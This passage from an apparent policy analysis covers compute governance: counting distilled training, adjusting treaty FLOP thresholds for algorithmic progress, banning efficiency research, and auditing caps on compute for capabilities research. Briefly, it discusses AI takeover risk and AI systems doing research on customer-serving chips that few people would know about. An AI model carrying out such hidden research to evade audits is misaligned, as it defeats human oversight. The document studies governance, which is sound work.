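A developer can train on text bought from another company's model without renting extra chips. The seller's chips generate the text, and the buyer's records show only a payment and a file. An agreement could count this computing toward the buyer's total only if someone could detect it.

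The seller's records show who bought how many tokens, but not what the buyer did with them. Dean and Larsen's logs include a field for whether customer exchanges are later used for training. In their example disclosure, 2% of the company's computing serves customers whose exchanges, or paraphrases of them, are used this way. The seller can fill in this field reliably for its own training, but would have to trust the buyer about anyone else's.

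The amount of computing involved can also be tiny. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax extracted from Claude had 2,000 tokens, and the model had 100 billion active parameters (both figures are guesses), generating them took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is half the amount at which the MIRI draft would require a developer to report a training run. Adding all of those operations to MiniMax's total would hardly change it, because they don't include the training of Claude, which is what makes the outputs valuable.

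Counting operations is therefore the wrong way to control training on another model's outputs. Model companies could instead verify the identity of bulk customers and forbid them to train on what they buy, but a determined customer could spread its purchases over thousands of accounts.

### Privacy and sovereignty

Customers have good reasons to dislike this record-keeping. A competitor can use the size and timing of a rental to work out when a new model is coming, and some cloud companies compete with their own customers. Users of AI services may also worry that inspectors will read their conversations.

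Most of the accounting doesn't require anyone to read customers' transcripts. Dean and Larsen's logs leave out the transcripts of customers who asked the company not to retain their data, but still record the account, chip type, time, model and number of tokens. Providers could likewise send a treaty body only each customer's verified identity and chip-hours, and the body could ask for more only when the combined total came near the limit. With a reporting threshold of several hundred H100s, most customers would never appear in the reports. A threshold as low as MIRI's sixteen would bring in university laboratories and small companies. Even totals can be sensitive, and Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of their agreement.

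The sovereignty objection is harder to meet with better record-keeping. Malaysia may not want Washington to decide which customers a data centre on its soil can serve. Under the November rule, the United States threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States replies that the chips depend on American technology and that buyers accept conditions when they import them. A treaty could better meet Malaysia's objection, since Malaysia would have agreed to the rules and could hold American data centres to the same ones. China would presumably insist on the same right, and American cloud companies would then have to disclose their largest customers to a body that includes China.

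## Adjusting a compute limit for better algorithms

Algorithms keep improving, so training compute would become a poorer guide each year to what models can do, even if inspectors could count every operation in every training run. Negotiators who want the limit to stay meaningful have to estimate how fast algorithms improve.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a chosen base year:

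Effective compute = C × g^t

The effective compute of a training run is C × g^t, where C is the run's total FLOP, g is the factor by which methods improve each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP in the base year will take 10^24 ÷ g^t FLOP t years later.

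These improvements are called algorithmic gains, but they can also come from a new architecture, cleaner training text, or a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the term "software progress" for this reason. It also says that the formula works badly for distilled models, because distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing teacher but doesn't help a developer surpass the best one.

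### Estimating the yearly gain

Researchers estimate g from models of different years and sizes. They fit a formula that predicts performance from size and date, then use it to calculate how much less compute a later model needs for the same result. They cannot observe g directly, because nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2023.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each model predicted standard texts. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and data:

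L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that remains however large the model gets. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow each year, so a newer model counts in the formula as a larger one trained on more text. Fitting the formula to the data shows how fast each factor grows. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so g is the product of the two yearly growth factors.

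By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That makes g about 2.7, which people usually round to 3, the figure in the MIRI draft. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a g between 1.8 and 6.3. The published version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a g between about 1.5 and 64. The estimate of the transformer's contribution alone, a factor of 7.2, is similarly uncertain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

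The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. If developers with the best methods use less data because they need less, the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more data, the error is reversed.

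Whitfill gives a rough indication of the size of the problem by comparing two estimates of the exponent β, which was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' data. If the problem accounted for the whole gap, the true growth rate would be a ninth of the estimate, and g would fall from 2.7 to about 1.1. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

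### Why later estimates disagree

Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, has since found a much faster rate than the draft uses. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year by the median line, and by a factor of about 60 by a weighted average.

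Individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 to 30,000, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, but still forecast a roughly 13-fold drop over the following year for one high score. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In one of Scher's comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Qwen2.5-72B took about ten times as much. MIRI's proposed ban, set at 10^24 FLOP, would have prohibited the older model but allowed the better one.

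Scher measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed for an *existing* capability falls. Algorithmic progress may be slower at the frontier, where developers are trying to reach capabilities nobody has yet. Developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and know that the goal is possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar split among 809 models. Greater compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Far below the frontier, the compute that a major developer needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years.

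The catch-up rate determines how soon a legal training run can match the best models that existed before the agreement. The frontier rate is the better guide to when a legal run could produce a model more dangerous than any of those.

Another way to estimate g is to measure how capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this with three families of Meta's Llama models and got a central estimate of 6. The first two families gave 5 and 4, but the third gave 20.

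*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a figure of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure and to a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the three similar numbers measure quite different things. For example, inference prices can fall while training requirements rise, because a developer can use more compute in training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

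Better data probably explains part of the gain. Epoch AI notes that a g of 10 implies a million-fold improvement in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far more than the differences in their design could explain. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) tried to separate the two effects with records from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest holds the model's size and data constant, and g was only about 1.6 under those conditions. Adding an estimate of the gains from better data and better use of data raised g to about 2.2. Gundlach thinks how developers used their data mattered more than its quality. GPT-2, for example, was trained on the same text many times.

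Ho and colleagues left out post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Part of that gain comes from extra compute at inference, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a yearly trend. Epoch AI's best guess of g for all training is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

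| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Training a small model with its size and data fixed |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.5–64) | Pre-training compute for the same text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1–50) | Compute for the same general capability, with distilled models left out |
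| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | A judgement covering pre-training and post-training |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16–60 | Least compute to match an existing score, 2023–2025 |

The estimates that include data, distillation and post-training are more relevant to a treaty meant to limit capability, because a violator could use all three, but they are also the least certain.

### Gains that depend on scale

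All these estimates use a single value of g for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training small transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that language models used before transformers. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Most of the other innovations tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

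The paper then extrapolates to 2023-sized runs of about 10^22 FLOP and estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a correction to the ratio of data to model size. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

On this account, part of the measured g comes from using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one old invention can yield larger gains as training runs grow, which an observer can mistake for a steady supply of new inventions. A cap on compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, so the cap would last longer than a g of 3 suggests.

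There are reasons not to rely on this finding. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and that the results for large runs are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is more easily explained by better data. MIRI's thresholds are also high enough that anyone training at the limit of 10^24 FLOP can already use the gains that appear at 10^22 FLOP. The finding is a reason to expect slower future gains under a cap, but it doesn't make present methods less effective below it.

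The study also shows that g depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A treaty that adjusts its limit by g would have to name the reference method and the size of run at which to compare.

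### What happens to the MIRI thresholds

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves training below 10^22 unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need only 10^22 after log(100) ÷ log(g) years. The largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, running at 40% utilisation, would need five years to produce that capability today. The table gives the time it would need three years from now, as well as the number of years until the capability needs only 10^22 FLOP.

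| Yearly gain | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough | Run on 16 H100s, three years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.8 years | 15 months |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 68 days |
| 10 | 2 years | 2 days |
| 20 | 18 months | 5 hours |

A run of 10^22 FLOP doesn't need a cluster, since one H100 at 40% utilisation would finish it in about nine and a half months. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary computer might take two to eight years.

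The table assumes that gains continue at the same rate under the agreement, but the draft restricts research to prevent that. MIRI describes its thresholds as two gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. The other is that 10^22 FLOP will still be too little after any illegal research that follows. Inspectors would check that runs between the two thresholds use only approved methods, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

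Even a perfect research ban would not undo the algorithmic gains made before the agreement starts. When MIRI chose its numbers in 2025, it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. After two years, a run at the ban threshold would match a 2025 run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 3, or 10^26 FLOP if g is 10. Negotiators would therefore have to recalculate the first threshold just before signing. Governments could not reverse these gains by seizing chips, because researchers would still know the methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and a failure to track chips as only difficult to reverse.

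### Limits that rise and limits that fall

Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to pick out the most advanced models for closer scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator who wants to keep scrutinizing only the most advanced models has to raise it.

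A threshold meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve, regardless of what the leading companies do. Suppose two thresholds start at 10^25 FLOP, one tracking the largest training runs and the other tracking a fixed capability. After two years, the first would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the second, if g is 3, would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. They would differ by a factor of 225, so one number can't serve both purposes for long.

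MIRI also distinguishes preventing superintelligence from keeping every new model below the present frontier, which someone worried about job losses might want. The second aim requires a lower limit. MIRI is mainly concerned with the first, but as a precaution it sets its limit low enough for the second.

### Ways to revise a limit

| Method | What the parties must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
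| Fixed limit | Total FLOP | Allows more capable models every year |
| Scheduled reduction | Total FLOP, on ever smaller clusters | The real g may differ from the schedule |
| Periodic review | The best methods found since the last review | Sudden advances between reviews, and deadlock |
| Continuous expert assessment | Unpublished research as it happens | Intrusive access and false alarms |
| Limit tied to measured capability | Test scores, and that the tested model used the best methods | Developers can influence the scores |

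A fixed limit is the easiest to check and explain. It could work if the research ban holds, or if the parties set the limit so low at the start that several years of algorithmic gains would still be harmless. For an agreement meant to last three years, the starting limit would have to be 27 times below the level the parties consider dangerous if g is 3, and 1,000 times below it if g is 10.

Under a scheduled reduction, the treaty could divide the limit by three each year. The parties would not have to agree on new evidence, but the schedule could be badly wrong. After three years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^22. If algorithms actually improved tenfold each year, a capability that first took 10^24 FLOP would by then take 10^21, and the limit would be 37 times too high. If they improved by a factor of only 1.6 each year, the limit would be more than six times stricter than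 necessary. The hardware threshold would also have to fall. At the same rate, a threshold of sixteen H100s would drop to about one H100 after two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to look for individual chips.

Periodic review lets the parties correct such errors. But another jump like the transformer could come between reviews, so the limit needs a margin for surprises as well as for ordinary progress. The parties also have to agree on each change. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft decides by unanimous consensus, so if changes to the limit needed its approval, the United States or China could block a reduction. One remedy is to make the reduction automatic unless the council votes to suspend it. Both governments would then have to agree to a suspension, so neither could block a reduction alone.

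Continuous assessment would put a permanent group of experts in charge of tracking progress. Public benchmarks could give them some warning when progress speeds up. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two or three months, but its method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed. The method also needs a steady supply of new leading models to score, which a ban would cut off, so the experts would have to rely on access to laboratories instead.

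Tying the limit to measured capability removes the need to estimate g. The technical body could train a reference model just below the limit with the best known methods, test it, and lower the limit if the score came too close to an agreed danger level. The body would then learn about the danger from a model it controls, but it would have to create that model first, which MIRI wants to avoid. The result also covers only the methods the body knows about.

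### Secret methods

To estimate g from finished models, researchers need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Companies often keep training compute secret and rarely publish their best methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others when training smaller models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more compute-efficient than those at the 10th. Inspectors who applied an average g to a particular laboratory could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

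Inspectors can't detect better training methods from chip records, because a chip performs the same operations whether the method is good or bad. The MIRI draft would give inspectors the code of every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so they would see the methods used in those runs. But a state could train its declared models with old methods and keep better ones secret. The secret methods would be a form of overhang, a reserve of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability once a limit ends or somebody breaks it. With a million H100-equivalents, a run that takes 10^27 FLOP by known methods would last 29 days. A secret tenfold improvement would cut this to about three days, while other governments would still expect the run to take a month.

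States also have little reason to reveal what they know. To argue for a lower limit, a government would have to show that better methods exist, which might teach those methods to its rivals, while a government that wanted to keep the limit high could stay silent.

To test a method it did obtain, the technical body could train models of several sizes with the old and new methods on the same data. Whitfill recommends such controlled experiments because they avoid the bias in comparisons of finished models. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale can show little advantage in small tests. To find out what a new method can do at 10^24 FLOP, the body might have to do a training run of nearly that size itself.

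## Limiting the research that makes training more efficient

Researchers need compute to find better training methods, because they usually test an idea by training models with and without it. A treaty that limits compute might therefore slow algorithmic gains without regulating research. The best available evidence suggests the effect would be modest, since researchers found many important methods with very little compute.

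### What past innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, who also co-authored the MIRI draft, estimated the FLOP used to train each model in the original paper and added them up. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

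This research can use very little compute in total. The inventors of the transformer trained all the models in their 2017 paper, including altered versions used to test what each part contributed, on one machine with eight chips. The training took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Because the result is identical, researchers only have to time a few steps instead of training a whole model. Some of these methods still needed a lot of hardware for those few steps. One way to divide a model among machines was tested on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

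Barnett then checked how many innovations various compute caps would have allowed. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, released in 2019, would still have allowed about half of them. A cap of eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would also have allowed about half. The table applies MIRI's thresholds to Barnett's estimates.

| MIRI threshold | Innovations that stayed within it |
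|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (no monitoring below this) | 24 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban above this) | 36 of 36 |
| 16 H100-equivalents (no registration up to this) | 15 of the 23 with known hardware |

MIRI's FLOP thresholds apply to single runs, while Barnett's totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so each run used less compute than the total for its paper. Nearly all the innovations that exceeded the hardware threshold are ways to spread training over many chips, and these are of little use to a violator with one small cluster.

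Compute limits may slow research more in future. Excluding the nine cases that used negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. But researchers had more chips every year over the period these trends cover, and Barnett thinks they used more compute at least partly because they had it.

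The study's other limits bias its results in different directions. Papers rarely report failed or preliminary experiments, so researchers used more compute than Barnett could count. But researchers who were short of compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner. Barnett also left out later tests at larger scale, the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of post-training. Post-training experiments may have needed less compute in the past, but reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of compute.

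Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whatever its value. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to the transformer and to a better balance between data and model size. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed the transformer, but the study that found the better balance used about 10^23 FLOP, far more than such a cap would permit.

Small experiments can also give misleading results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested innovations on small models. Combining the ones that help at every scale improved the models as much as up to 3.5 times more compute would. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale showed little benefit in small tests or made the model worse, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Researchers under a compute cap might therefore discard ideas that would have worked in a large run.

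They would also have more reason to look for ways to train with less compute. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that developers with rapidly growing compute neglect efficiency gains that are hard to find, and that restricting compute could lead them to search for those gains. If some of the methods they found also worked at large scale, models could be more capable once the restriction ended. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

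### Banning some research

The MIRI draft's answer is to restrict four kinds of research directly.

| Restricted research | Danger to the agreement |
|---|---|
| Training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Smaller clusters become dangerous |
| Distributed training, and methods designed to evade the thresholds | Developers can train outside monitored facilities |
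| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | New factories could escape tracking |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | A hidden data centre needs less power |

Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to include the power to restrict approaches other than today's machine learning, such as imitating the brain more closely. These might need so little compute that counting chips would not help. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

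A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. States would have to monitor "controlled" research and open it to review, and prevent anyone from doing, teaching or publishing "banned" research. The division could move the boundary as the field changed, and researchers could ask it where the boundary lay.

Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report banned methods they discovered by accident. For international checks, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, possibly with someone from the home government watching. The officials could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. States could offer whistleblowers money and asylum.

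Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If each interviewer did two interviews a week, 100 interviewers could see all 5,000 staff twice a year. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and seeing all of them twice a year would take 1,400 interviewers.

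Inspectors would also look for signs of banned research in the methods developers use. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would compare the developer's code with a list of approved methods. A method that isn't on the list would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method is approved, not judge whether it improves efficiency "dramatically".

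But the list only works for declared runs. Two-thirds of the innovations Barnett studied took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, so their inventors could have developed them under the MIRI draft without declaring any training.

### Freedom, feasibility and AI researchers

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it as necessary and point to precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

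These precedents leave legal and practical questions open. American courts have never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Nuclear weapons design is also a narrower subject than machine learning. A better way to train a general-purpose language model might also help a hospital train a model to read scans, so the exemption for applications would produce constant disputes.

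Governments could also use the register of researchers to control critics. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their agreement could be abused for authoritarian ends, and suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency to limit this. They think the present course is riskier, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power.

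Limits on this research would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear testing, because testing a nuclear weapon requires nuclear material, while someone can develop a training method with a few rented chips and email it abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or even tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but they argue that most researchers want legal, paid work, so ending funding and publication would stop much of the research. They also suggest following the example of the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

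An imperfect ban can still be useful. If it reduced the yearly algorithmic gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would come within reach of an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP after 11.4 years instead of 4.2. This argument applies best to private researchers. A government with a secret programme would control the agency meant to find it, so detection would depend on foreign interviewers, spies and whistleblowers.

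AI systems that do research weaken the scheme further. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Interviews and whistleblower rewards are designed for human researchers. If many copies of a model did the research on chips meant for serving customers, only a few people would need to know.

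MIRI's reply is to stop before models can do AI research, but this becomes less convincing as AI does more of it. Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that could still help. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would then have to recognise when a model was doing AI research.

### Software overhang

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (November 2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean or how to carry it out. The same week, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a concrete proposal for it. Their proposal would let researchers study what they like but limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

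Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why delaying large training runs isn't enough. If research continues during the delay, methods improve while nobody can use them at full scale, which Lifland calls a software overhang. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime.

Slowing the research reduces this overhang but can create an overhang of hardware. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal on these grounds, because the plan would pause software progress while the parties built up huge amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, they could use all of it at once. Lifland and colleagues recognise this danger, and their plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the parties could destroy each other's chips.

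### Logging, classifying and auditing

Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs a verified account of how companies use their compute. Otherwise, a company could obey the limit on the chips that auditors see and break it on others. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no hidden compute.

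Dean and Larsen's procedure for producing that account starts with the company's log of workloads, which links related jobs so that an auditor who finds an experiment can see which AI agent started it and what other jobs it launched. The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit and classifies each workload using a mix of AI and human judgement.

The company then publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects that it reported as research unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to be selected. A sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project if such projects made up 10% of that compute, but only a 45% chance if they made up 2%.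 Readers would also have to recognise a misclassified project from its description.

Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in a document that carries legal liability, such as their financial reports, so that executives have a reason to check the figures themselves.

The table shows their two example disclosures for an imaginary company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

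| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers whose exchanges later help to train models | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A cap would limit the combined share in the first two rows, which falls from 66% to 20%. No company has to follow this scheme, but Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own compute allocation and plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

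### The 15% cap

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any single detail of their proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to negotiate something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

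The estimate assumes that such an explosion is coming soon, that companies comply from the start date, and that less compute means slower research. An earlier calculation by Lifland and colleagues shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Their proposal allowed companies to use 5% of their compute for capabilities research and required them to use 25% for safety research. They assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research, which doubled the effective share to 10%.

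A 15% cap on compute for capabilities research could slow that research, even though Barnett's figures suggest that individual innovations need little compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents would still have 150,000 for capabilities research. At 40% utilisation, these could repeat the experiments behind the most compute-intensive of Barnett's 36 innovations in less than two hours. But companies already use far more compute for experiments than for final runs, presumably because most ideas fail and they want to test many at once. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so as they replace people, a cap would limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments.

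A percentage cap also weakens as a company buys chips. If a company cut internal research from 66% to 15% of its compute, and its total compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI chips, its research compute would return to its original amount after about 19 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on total compute for internal research. This cap would not loosen as the company grew, but it would depend more heavily on an accurate count of the company's chips.

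Dean and Larsen do not think their basic auditing method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a powerful reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under a cap. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, which is 40% more. Besides compute outside the company, they worry most that companies will label capabilities research as something else. This doesn't require a deliberate lie, since each team can choose the more convenient interpretation of an unclear rule.

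Starting in April 2027, a California bill from December 2026, SB 27, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, though it doesn't yet give a percentage, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see gaps in its accounting. The bill exempts models that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so companies could do their research with smaller models, which better algorithms keep making more capable. It would also let each developer choose how to count its operations, so a developer could pick the method that gives the lowest research share.

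The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers a conditional rule. Under this rule, policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies would face incentives to move compute away from that research only after a threshold had been crossed. This avoids slowing useful research unnecessarily, but it requires someone to measure the risk in time.

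### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Any cap on capabilities research depends on distinguishing it from other research. Some work, such as training a larger model, is easy to classify. Work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify because it makes models less likely to give harmful answers and also much more useful.

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A company's internal use of its models has to be divided by purpose. Using a coding agent would count toward the cap when it speeds up training, but not when it helps build a safety test.

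Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather the cap cover some harmless work than miss some capabilities research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, but they reject it because they think companies should be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because giving outside customers access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would exempt narrowly defined safety and product work, but suggest dropping those exemptions if auditors find them too hard to apply. Small jobs matter little under any definition, since the cap is on total compute.

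A broad definition is harder to game, but it makes safety research that also improves capabilities compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same limited compute, so a company might drop the safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) recommends that accounting standards leave little room for gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risk, but these two aims conflict here.

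The overlap also affects whether a cap on capabilities research is necessary. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that can take extra compute for safety research either from customers or from capabilities research. With an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking the compute from customers early reduced the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan also found that fixing the shares in advance has little downside, unless safety research also advances capabilities.

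Lifland and colleagues propose to avoid most of the classification by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for the work and then have to share it with competitors. They would first require companies to use at least around 5% of their compute for safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and later raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. However, companies may keep their best models and code out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant.

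For an international deal, the AI Futures Project goes further and recommends making all AI research public. This would make verification easier and give companies less reason to do capabilities research. The MIRI draft instead forbids publishing banned research, because any violator could use a published method. The choice depends partly on how many chips inspectors have missed. A violator with very few chips could do little with a published method, but one with thousands could use it to train a forbidden model sooner.

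## Checking what declared chips are doing

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors need to know whether the chips are doing only the work the owners report. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an agreement that bans large training runs but lets AI services continue depends on telling the two apart.

### Comparing independent totals

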